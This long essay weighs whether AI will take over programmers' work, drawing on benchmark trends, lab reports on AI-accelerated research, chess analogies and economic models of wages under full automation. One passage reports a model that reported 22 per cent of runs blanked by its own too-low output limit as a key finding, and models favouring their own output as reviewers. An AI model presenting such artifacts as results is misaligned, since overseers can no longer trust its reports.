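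Scores on SWE-bench, a test in which an AI has to fix reported faults in real programs, have risen just as steeply. According to Quispe and Xu, the best model solved about 2 per cent of the problems in late 2023, and another model solved over 70 per cent of a human-checked selection in May 2025. Even close observers have underestimated this progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a researcher now at METR revisits the forecasts they made in mid-January about software engineering for the whole of 2026. The forecasts looked much too conservative within weeks.

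But somebody has already chosen the goal of each of these tasks and worked out how to mark the answer. The programmer who makes software for vets uses much of her judgement to do those two things.

### Tasks without an answer key

AI has improved fastest on tasks where a computer can check the work. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever succeeded, so each attempt has to be judged. Software tests can judge code in seconds, but it may take a year to learn whether a product plan was good. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that the recent speed-up was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that tasks whose answers are harder to check might not have seen the same gains.

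METR has started testing such tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes an experiment in which models designed new tests of AI ability and METR's researchers found none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". These findings need not conflict, because a design can be competent and still not worth using. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish. One year's rise in a rough grade is weak evidence about when AI might take over the judgement, but it is some evidence that models' judgement is improving.

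Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, ran a similar test on its own work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks that the staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and marked the results against the requirements for a human employee. A score of 100 per cent would mean Epoch could hand the task over to AI. In October the two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent. Hong and colleagues point out that the models may be earning the easier marks, so the score doesn't mean AI is 65 per cent of the way to automating the work. The models proposed promising research directions, for example, but struggled to turn them into workable experiments.

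GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output length limit too low, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. An experienced researcher would probably have been suspicious of the blanks and checked the settings. In programming, the same mistake would be to treat a failure caused by a broken test as evidence about the program.

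*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models in November, and none met the staff standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent when graded by hand, against 65 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra, and two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a problem if they are used as reviewers.

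AI's failure on every task is less conclusive than it seems, because Hong and colleagues had removed a chart-making task that Fable 5.1 usually did acceptably on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch drops each task once AI can do it, AI will always fail the remaining tasks. The number of tasks Epoch removes each year would better measure how fast its work is being automated.

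OpenAI has published success rates for agents on its own research work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents finished 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 79 per cent of checks on training runs, the long computations that produce a new model. They failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a finished model. The agents were better at this kind of checking than at this kind of coding, which fits badly with the idea that AI will do the coding and leave people the checking.

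In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses internal figures from OpenAI and Google to attack forecasts based on METR's chart. Naam measures the length of task that AI completes 80 per cent of the time, which is a stricter standard than the usual one. Extrapolating from benchmark scores gives 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's estimate for its own work and 177 times Google's, which puts those estimates at about twelve and nine minutes.

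The twelve-minute figure and agents finishing nearly half of the tasks that take two to four hours can both be true if success falls slowly as tasks get longer. A logistic curve through OpenAI's two figures crosses 50 per cent at roughly two hours, about a thirteenth of METR's 27 hours. If horizons inside companies grew as fast as METR's, a thirteenfold gap would mean a delay of about thirteen months. Naam says they grow more slowly, and that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, the delay will get longer every month.

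Naam also answers critics who say that some of the companies' tasks may be impossible, or that Anthropic may be well ahead of OpenAI and Google. Impossible tasks would lower the success rate at every length and make agents look worse than they are. Four months is also a short period for a trend. Still, Naam's comparison is probably the best evidence against reading METR's chart as a forecast of when AI will replace programmers, since it uses the kind of work employees assign.

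### What AI companies report about their own work

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It reports that about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of the code.

That share measures the number of changes, not the hours engineers spent on them. The 88 per cent includes both changes that took an engineer all day and changes that needed a single correction. If the average human contribution fell from an hour to five minutes, the share would stay at 88 per cent, but the same changes would take a twelfth of the labour. The figure does show that agents rarely finish a change on their own, but it is much weaker evidence of how many engineers Google needs.

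By 29 November Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads Google DeepMind, was calling recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The emphasis has changed since the October report, but this doesn't flatly contradict it, because AI could help a lot with parts of the work without significantly speeding up the whole.

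*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes a study that METR conducted from inside Anthropic. METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. If AI accounts for somewhat more than half of the extra progress, it has raised the pace to a little over 1.5 times what it was. That is compatible with Anthropic's statement in August that the speed-up had not yet reached twofold.

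Outsiders can't check this finding. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR could share its overall conclusions freely, so the finding deserves some weight, but less than a published dataset would.

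OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that people still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. It also says that the company has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI is aiming for an automated researcher by March 2028. That researcher would presumably judge which results to pursue, so the company intends to automate some of the decisions it now leaves to people.

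### Human and machine pairs in chess

Chess was an earlier test of whether a person adds anything to a machine that can beat everyone. IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The next year, Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both could consult a computer. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, but this time they drew 3–3 because the computers cancelled his advantage in calculation.

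In 2005 a website held a "freestyle" chess tournament, open to people, computers and any combination of them. Kasparov later wrote that a strong player with an ordinary laptop could beat Hydra, a chess supercomputer. The winners were two American amateurs running three computers at once, who beat grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov credited their skill at querying the computers and comparing the results. People who expect AI to complement programmers like to cite this story, and the amateurs do seem a lot like a developer supervising several agents.

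In chess, a person working with a program probably had an advantage over a program alone for ten to fifteen years. There is no agreed date for its end, but by the second half of the 2010s few strong players thought a person could improve on the best programs' choice of move. In correspondence chess, where players have days to think and may use computers, nearly every game at the highest level now ends in a draw.

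The evidence for those years is thinner than the story's fame suggests. It comes from a few online tournaments whose entrants brought their own hardware and software, so a winning team may have had better computers. Nobody assigned players at random to compete with or without a human partner. The draws are also hard to interpret, because perfect play in chess probably leads to a draw, and a person who made a strong program slightly better might not have improved its results.

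As a program improves, its human partner can stop being useful without getting any worse. Suppose a program makes a mistake on one move in ten, and its partner spots half of the mistakes but also wrongly overrules one good move in twenty. Over 1,000 moves, the partner corrects 50 mistakes and introduces 45, a small gain. If the program's error rate halves, the same partner corrects 25 and introduces about 48, so the pair does worse than the program alone. In this example, the partner helps only when the program's error rate is above about 9 per cent. The same calculation applies to a programmer who reviews an agent's changes.

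Programmers are in some ways better placed than chess players to overrule an AI. A chess player who disagrees with the program has little to go on except a sense of the position, but a programmer can write a test, look at the records or ask a customer, so she need not reject many good changes by mistake. Chess also has a fixed goal, which lets a program play millions of games against itself and learn from the results. But nobody can tell from the code whether a vet's customers will find three reminders a day annoying, and next year they may want something else.

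But a lot of programming has goals nearly as fixed as checkmate. An agent can clearly tell whether a page loads faster or whether a database has been moved without losing a record. Chess is a reasonable guide to such work but a poor one to deciding what vets need, partly because the vets don't know yet either.

### Whether decisions keep moving upward

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep moving on to harder decisions, because a decision that every company delegates to AI gives none of them an advantage.

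Suppose two companies sell booking software to vets, and both let the same AI choose their next features. They will choose much the same ones, and neither will gain on the other. An employee who can see something the AI misses is then very valuable. This is a good argument as long as a person with AI still makes some decisions better than AI alone.

The argument from competition fails if AI also becomes better at the harder decisions. Companies would still look for an advantage, but they could get it from the records of more veterinary practices, a trusted name, lower prices or more computing power. Udinmwen reports that some AI researchers already run up bills of as much as $23,000 a day for coding agents, so a company could easily outspend its rival. Competition removes the advantage from decisions that companies delegate to AI, but it doesn't guarantee that a person will make the next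 valuable one. In correspondence chess, for example, everyone delegates the calculation, and people have had plenty of time to find a higher level at which to outplay each other, but most games are draws.

There are also fewer high-level decisions to make. A software company might make thousands of small design choices in a year, a few dozen choices about features, and one or two about which market to be in. Ten programmers can't all move from making small design choices to choosing markets. They could if the company launched ten products, but that depends on how much more software people will buy.

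Programmers as a whole can move up to harder decisions only if they learn to make them faster than AI does. An engineer needs about five years to become experienced, while AI's test designs went from clearly unacceptable to borderline in one year. Programmers who already know the business have a head start over beginners.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger for decisions about aims. An AI might predict accurately how much a pet-food maker would pay for pet owners' addresses, but whether to sell them depends on what the company is willing to do. Delegating that choice would mean adopting somebody else's aims. But the choice belongs to the company's owners, its customers and perhaps a regulator, and it takes no programming skill. Leaving it to people would therefore protect human control over software more than programmers' jobs.

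### Accountability as a choice

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that societies can keep requiring a person to be responsible for a program, and they are right that this is a political choice rather than a technical fact. Medicine and aviation already require this, and airliners still carry two pilots although the autopilot does most of the flying.

The choice is easier while AI is unreliable. Baumann and colleagues found that hands-off AI code has several times as many security flaws as human code, so a rule that someone must check it costs little compared with the harm the rule prevents. If agents came to make fewer mistakes than their reviewers, the rule would cost money and, by the chess arithmetic, could let in more faults. Voters might still want it, but companies would have a much better case against it.

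Public unease about automation can protect a job for decades and then fade, as it did for elevator operators once passengers got used to riding alone. People have less to be uneasy about with software, since most users never learn who checked a program and wouldn't notice if nobody had.

Accountability also need not create much work for programmers. A software company could accept liability for its agents' code, insure against the damage, and employ a few people to set standards and investigate failures. A law could require a qualified person to approve each change, but that person might approve hundreds a day. Software crosses borders easily, so a strict rule in one country could send the work abroad unless it covered all software sold in that country.

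Some reasons for keeping people responsible don't depend on AI's error rate. If a program refuses someone a benefit, that person can reasonably want an official who can explain the decision and change it. These reasons apply more to courts, hospitals, welfare offices and weapons than to booking systems, so accountability will probably protect programmers in regulated fields for longer than others. How many programmers it protects will depend on laws that legislators mostly haven't written.

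### The race between execution and verification

Catalini and colleagues (2026), whose economic model Quispe and Xu summarise, consider what happens while AI still needs people to check its work. They describe the transition to AI as a race between the falling cost of automated execution and people's limited capacity to verify what machines produce, with verification becoming the constraint as execution gets cheaper.

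In an invented example, an agent's work on one feature costs £400 at first and halves in price every year, while checking that work takes an engineer three hours at £50 an hour.

| Years from now | Agent's work | Human checking | Total | Checking as share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | £400 | £150 | £550 | 27% |
| 2 | £100 | £150 | £250 | 60% |
| 4 | £25 | £150 | £175 | 86% |
| 6 | £6 | £150 | £156 | 96% |

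By the sixth year almost all the money in the table goes on the engineer, but the table assumes that the company checks every feature. The company would do that only while checking saves more than it costs. If a fault does £2,000 of damage and a check always finds it, a £150 check is worthwhile as long as more than 7.5 per cent of features contain a fault. If the damage is £100,000, checking is worthwhile until the rate falls below 0.15 per cent. As AI improves, human checks therefore become unnecessary first where failures do little damage, and much later where they are dangerous.

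AI can further reduce the need for human checking by doing some of it. Suppose a tenth of features are faulty, and an AI reviewer catches 80 per cent of the faults for a few pounds. Only 2 per cent of features then still have a fault. If a fault would cost £2,000, a human check saves £40 on average and is no longer worth doing. If it would cost £100,000, the check saves £2,000 on average, so the engineer keeps that work.

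If the AI reviewer tends to miss the same faults as the writer and catches only 20 per cent of the faults, a human check still saves £160 and remains just worthwhile. So how often an AI reviewer repeats the writer's mistakes matters at least as much as how good it is on average. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work, which suggests that this problem is real for now. But OpenAI's agents managed 79 per cent of training-run checks, which suggests that it doesn't affect every kind of checking equally.

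The race also affects programmers unequally. In Quispe and Xu's model, able developers can verify an agent's work more easily, so they gain more from delegating. Another model they cite, by Ide and Talamàs (2025), predicts that AI that works by itself mostly benefits the most knowledgeable people, while AI that only assists mostly benefits the least knowledgeable. This matches the hiring evidence, in which experienced engineers kept their places and juniors lost theirs. But in all these models people check or direct at least part of the work, so the models describe the period before AI takes over the judgement and can't show whether that period will end.

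### Forecasts of full automation

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, writes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel 2026, 13 November) that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. He now expects AI as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, "and possibly only a couple of months", and AI that matches the best experts in every field by 2030. He changed his mind because of AI's progress in fields where answers are easy to verify, and what that progress implied for AI research.

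In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) calls the idea that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work "totally wrong". He was replying to a reader who uses AI at work every day and objected that Patel's essay didn't match what he was seeing. Patel answered that he had argued for a year and a half that these models lack basic learning abilities, which limits their productivity. His forecast therefore depends on AI research removing the weaknesses that currently protect programmers. He expects that to happen quickly because the research itself will be automated.

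Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might speed up its own development, says in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that METR's findings at Anthropic make it much more likely that AI will soon fully automate AI research. He thinks they only moderately strengthen the case that progress would then accelerate all the way to superintelligence, because experiments need computing power and a shortage of it could still hold researchers back later. Automated AI research may matter to programmers even without that acceleration, because an AI that can choose research directions, run the experiments and judge the results is already doing much of the work that Narayanan and Kapoor expect humans to keep doing.

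Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the scenario *AI 2027*, debated the question on Patel's podcast on 27 November. They disagreed less than Patel had expected. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at about 20 per cent, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50 per cent. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, and for 2027 he expects more modest advances, such as AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and guide robots to fold laundry at about human speed.

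These forecasts come from people who think about AI for a living and may be too impressed by progress in their own field. Their dates also moved a lot in 2026 and could move again in either direction. But even Erdil, whose forecast is the cautious one, thinks full automation is as likely as not by 2040. A programmer who starts work at 22 in 2026 will be 36 then, with about thirty years left before retirement.

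## What human work would earn if machines could do every task

Suppose full automation arrives during that programmer's career, and AI can do every task in her week better than she can. Many economists think somebody would still pay her to work. Machines that are better at everything still can't do everything at once, so their owners have to choose what to use them for. This argument rests on *comparative advantage*, which the economist David Ricardo used two centuries ago to explain why countries trade. It implies that people should do the tasks where their disadvantage relative to the machines is smallest.

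Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, gives the example of a venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary but employs him anyway, because an hour spent typing is an hour not spent on deals. Smith accepts that AI may one day beat people at every conceivable task. He still thinks it possible, and perhaps likely, that most people would have well-paid jobs, because computing power would be limited, like the venture capitalist's time.

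### A machine-hour and a person's hour

Take two tasks, software design and bug triage, which means sorting reported faults by urgency and likely cause. The figures are invented.

| | Design, units per hour | Triage, units per hour | Design given up for each unit of triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Person | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The machine is ten times as productive as the person at design but only two and a half times as productive at triage. An hour of her triage frees the machine for 0.4 of an hour, in which it can do as much design as she would in four hours, so she should do triage.

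Her pay depends on what a machine-hour costs. If it rents for $2 and produces five units of triage, each unit costs $0.40, and a company won't pay a person more than that per unit. She does two units an hour, so she earns $0.80. If computing power is so scarce that the rent is $100, triage costs $20 a unit and she earns up to $40 an hour. She would earn less if there were more than enough people to do all the triage, because they would compete with each other. But she wouldn't earn less than $10, because she could make a unit of design instead.

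At either rent, she can earn at most 0.4 times the hourly rent of the machine, so the rent must be at least $50 for her to earn $20 an hour. Comparative advantage guarantees her useful work, but that work may not pay enough to live on.

Readers told Smith that computing power would become extremely cheap. He replied, in an update on Noahpinion, that abundance doesn't undermine the argument, because more AI makes society richer, a richer society wants more from AI, and so the value of AI's best uses rises "without limit". He is only half right. A better machine produces more in an hour, so its rent may well go up. But the rent also depends on how many machines there are, and it needn't rise at all if companies build data centres as fast as people find uses for them.

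Smith's more careful claim is that people will keep good jobs if something limits AI without limiting people. Chip factories could be such a limit, since the cost of building one doubles about every four years. Energy would not be a suitable limit because people need it too, and the owners of AI might outbid them for it. When Smith reposted the essay in 2026, he described it as a case for some legal restriction on data centres, which implies that good pay depends partly on laws that keep AI from taking too much of the energy and land people need.

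### Why comparative advantage did not save horses

In the early 1980s, the Nobel-winning economist Wassily Leontief used an analogy similar to the ditch-digging one. In a passage that Fabius Maximus (2015) reproduces, he compared computers to bulldozers, which do earth-moving jobs that the strongest labourers and draft animals never could. But he expected people's role in production to shrink like that of horses in farming, which "was first diminished and then eliminated".

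Brynjolfsson and McAfee report in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* that the number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, even as railways and the telegraph spread. By 1960 the number had fallen to three million.

Before the petrol engine, machines created work for horses in the same ways that economists expect AI to create work for people. According to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, a horse could pull fifty times as much cargo on a canal as on a road. Railways cut the daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester from 29 to one in about three years, but horses still had to carry people and goods to and from the stations. The number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

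Horses also had a comparative advantage, even as tractors replaced them. In the same essay's example, a horse can plough one acre a day or haul five ton-miles, while a tractor can plough five acres or haul fifty ton-miles. The horse should plough, because each acre it ploughs frees the tractor to haul ten more ton-miles. But if hauling those ten ton-miles earns less than the horse costs to keep for a day, the farmer is better off without the horse. Tractors even lowered that cost, and the price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930. Horses were still replaced, probably because stables and the farmer's time did not get cheaper as well.

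If a programmer earned $0.80 an hour, AI might make food and clothes so cheap that $0.80 buys more than it does today, or data centres might push up the price of energy and land until it buys less.

### How far people differ from horses

A programmer who owned shares in the companies that run the machines would still have an income after her pay had collapsed. But Brynjolfsson and McAfee quote the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that the poorer half of every known society owns little more than 5 per cent of its wealth. Programmers can save more than most people, yet replacing the median American developer's $135,980 a year would take about $2.7 million invested at 5 per cent. Returns would probably be higher in an economy that AI was expanding quickly, but that would only help people who already had savings.

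People can also vote themselves a share of the machines' output. Alaska pays its residents a dividend from its oil revenues, which came to $1,884 each in 2014, or about five dollars a day. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) argues that if output grew as fast as full automation would allow, a small share of it would make up for falling wages. The ability to vote is probably the most important difference between people and horses, but it protects people's incomes, not their jobs.

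The ability to learn new tasks may not protect people's earnings if machines can do every task. *Software Engineers Are Not Horses* points out that a horse sold only two services, carrying and pulling, and the engine did both. Engineers specify, verify, persuade and teach, and a tool that writes code makes them better at their jobs, whereas engines did nothing for horses. But canals had made horses far more productive, and horses had also found new work beside the railways, and neither helped them once a machine could do everything they did.

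If machines could do every task, new tasks wouldn't help people either. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, argue that new jobs recombine old mental operations. "Prompt engineering", for example, consists of deciding what output one wants, writing a request, reading the result and judging whether to try again. A machine that can do all of those can do the new job as soon as somebody invents it. *Software Engineers Are Not Horses* disputes the premise, holding that nobody is close to automating everything people do for each other. *You are not a horse* similarly objects that the assumption of perfect substitution "is doing all the work". Both may be right, but their objections concern AI's progress and leave open what people would earn if the premise came true.

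People might still find paid work because some customers want a person. They go to the theatre, choose a bar for its staff and hire a coach for encouragement they can't get from a video. A few horses kept their jobs in racing and pony rides for a similar reason. But hardly anybody chooses booking software because a person wrote it. A weaker argument is that people, unlike horses, are also customers, so companies need well-paid workers to buy what the machines make. The owners of the machines could spend or invest the money instead, and Brynjolfsson and McAfee note that even infinite demand for transport would have done little for horses.

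### Restrepo's model

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out the limiting case formally. He assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all economically valuable work, needs only a finite amount of computing power for each task. This includes physical work, which AI would do by controlling machines. He also assumes that the total amount of computing power keeps growing without limit. Pay then converges to

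wage = *A* × CEU

Here *A* is the output that one more unit of computing power produces. CEU stands for compute-equivalent units, the computing power needed to reproduce a person's work in whichever of their tasks needs the most. In the example above, *A* is the rent and the person's CEU is 0.4 machine-hours. Restrepo finds that *A* settles at a fixed value above zero, so pay stays above zero but does not keep pace with the economy. If AI also does the scientific research, pay in his model can rise as technology improves, though still more slowly than output.

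Labour's share of income shrinks towards zero as computing power grows, even if nobody's pay falls. The share can be no larger than the computing power equivalent to all human work, divided by the sum of that amount and the computing power that actually exists. If the machines had ten times the capacity of the workforce, workers would get at most an eleventh of national income, and at a thousand times, at most about 0.1 per cent.

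Restrepo cites estimates of 10²¹ operations per second for the world's computers, based on 2023 figures, and 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ for one human brain. If replacing a worker took as much computing power as a brain has, the world's computers could replace only 1,000 to 100,000 people, and human work would be extremely valuable. But coding agents already write most of the code at leading AI companies using a fraction of the world's computing power, so reproducing a programmer's work probably takes far less than a brain's worth. In Restrepo's model, programmers' pay is proportional to the computing power needed to reproduce their work, so the less it takes, the less they earn.

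Fortune (2026) described Restrepo's paper as arguing that AI won't take over most human work, because most of it isn't important enough. Restrepo calls this only an "intriguing possibility". He distinguishes *bottleneck* work, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, from *supplementary* work, which doesn't. Producing energy is bottleneck work, while hospitality and design may be supplementary. In his model, machines eventually take on all the bottleneck work, perhaps alongside people, but may leave some supplementary work to people alone.

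A power grid's control software would be a bottleneck, while a vet's text-message reminders might well be supplementary. A programmer could therefore keep the job of improving the reminders because the machines would be more useful elsewhere. But she would have to charge less than the machines would cost, so her salary could still fall.

These results depend heavily on AI being able to do every essential task. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) instead assumes that machines can't do one essential kind of physical work. If physical and cognitive work each receive a fixed share of income, workers as a whole keep the physical share permanently. If that share is 30 per cent, they get 30 per cent of an economy that keeps growing. Programmers would gain only by moving into the physical work.

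*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) replies to Restrepo that people would be missed, because somebody has to decide what the machines are for, verify their output and accept liability for it. The paper predicts that unverified AI work will pile up, looking like output while damaging the economy. This is a plausible danger during the transition. But if machines could do every task, they could verify output as well as people can, which would leave people with liability and the choice of aims.

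### Korinek and Suh's scenarios

In Korinek and Suh's model, machines take over tasks in order of how much computing they need, starting with the least. Once machines can do a task, a unit of capital does it exactly as well as a worker. Workers earn more than a unit of capital as long as they are scarce relative to the tasks that only they can do. If there are *K* units of capital per worker, that advantage disappears when the automated share of tasks reaches *K*/(1 + *K*). With one unit per worker this happens at 50 per cent, and with ten units at 91 per cent. Pay therefore depends on how fast investment adds capital compared with how fast tasks are automated, and Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios for this.

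| Scenario | What machines take over | What happens to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, without end | Rises for ever |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | Rises slightly, then collapses before machines reach the last task |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | Collapses after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, but never all of them | Collapses, then starts to recover around year 9 |

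Pay collapses but stays above zero. With Korinek and Suh's parameter values, a worker's pay falls by about 64 per cent, from 1.40 units at the start to 0.50 after full automation, and then stays there while output grows by 18 per cent a year. The size of the fall depends on the parameter values, so its direction matters more.

This seems to contradict Restrepo, who proves that total wages never fall below their level before AGI. He shows that a group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. But his starting economy has no computing power, and workers without machines in Korinek and Suh's model would also earn 0.50. The floor in both models is therefore what people could earn if machines did nothing. Workers today earn well above that, because machines already do many tasks and make the remaining ones more valuable. So pay could fall far below today's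 level without contradicting Restrepo's result. That result also covers only workers as a whole, so programmers could lose even if total wages rose.

The guarantee also assumes that people and computing power are the only scarce resources. People in a zone without AI would have to outbid data centres for land and energy. Korinek and Suh add to their model a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, which receives a tenth of income. Pay then peaks after about ten years and ends up no higher than the return on a unit of capital, even in the business-as-usual scenario. In another extension, AI speeds up research, and pay rises again after the collapse. They expect both forces to matter but don't model them together.

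Voters could also slow automation down. Korinek and Suh calculate that a government trying to make wages grow as fast as possible would start slowing automation after about 14 years in the baseline scenario. Wages would then keep growing instead of collapsing. The economy would lose little output at first, but eventually it would lose almost all of the output it could have had.

### What would keep people in programming

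So far the machines' only advantage has been cost, but a company also cares about what can go wrong. Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, derive a condition for giving a task to AI instead of a person:

*C*(AI) + *λR*(AI) < *C*(person) + *λR*(person)

*C* is the direct cost, *R* is the risk and *λ* is how heavily the organisation weighs risk. The cost of AI includes the cost of training it, spread over all its uses. The risks of using AI are unreliable work, breaches of the rules and damage to the organisation's reputation. The risks of employing a person include the risk that they make mistakes, are absent or leave.

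Suppose a company needs a person or an AI to approve changes to a hospital's drug-dosing program. In this invented example, with *λ* set to 1, a person costs £150 per change and carries a risk worth £20, for a total of £170. The AI costs £5 but carries a risk worth £170, of which £100 is the risk of breaking a rule requiring a named person to sign. Its total is £175, so the person keeps the task. If legislators relax the rule and that part of the risk falls to £50, the AI's total drops to £125 and the company gives it the whole task. The basic model has no gradual handover because the company always chooses the cheaper option. The company splits a task only if the two totals are equal or if something like a minimum human share forces it to.

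Banerjee and colleagues take the person's cost as given, but it would fall if full automation cut programmers' pay. At £30 per change, the person's total cost would be £50, and she would keep the task even under the relaxed rule, doing the same work for a fifth of the pay.

Legal responsibility could protect some programming jobs as it protects judges. Korinek and Suh use the term *nostalgic jobs* for work that society reserves for people even after machines can do it, such as the work of priests, judges and lawmakers. They doubt that all such jobs would last, since human judges would be hard to defend if AI ones were demonstrably fairer. In software, the closest equivalents are the people who approve programs in regulated fields.

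Customers who want someone answerable may not need a programmer. A vet whose software loses her appointments wants somebody to pick up the phone, fix the problem and pay for the damage. The software company could hire a friendly receptionist to answer the phone and buy insurance to cover the damage. Restrepo goes further and argues that enough computing power could make up for any missing "human touch", as with an AI therapist that is always available and never tires. Some clients would probably still pay for a human consultant to sit with their staff and work out what they need, but they would mostly be buying another person's company and attention.

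Nobody appears to have estimated how many programming jobs such reasons would support, and Banerjee and colleagues explicitly leave employment out of their model. The possible range is wide. According to Bureau of Labor Statistics figures, the United States has about 1.72 million software developers, about 19 per cent of whom work in finance, insurance and manufacturing. As a rough example, suppose the law kept people answerable for software only in those industries, and that this took six hours of each developer's forty-hour week, the time the programmer at the veterinary software company spends on reviewing. That would come to about 49,000 full-time jobs, or 3 per cent of the present number.

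If those industries then used ten times as much software and people checked all of it as carefully, there would be 490,000 jobs. If they used the same amount as now and each person approved changes ten times as fast, there would be 4,900. Including hospitals and government would raise all three figures. The biggest unknown is how long a person would have to spend on each check.
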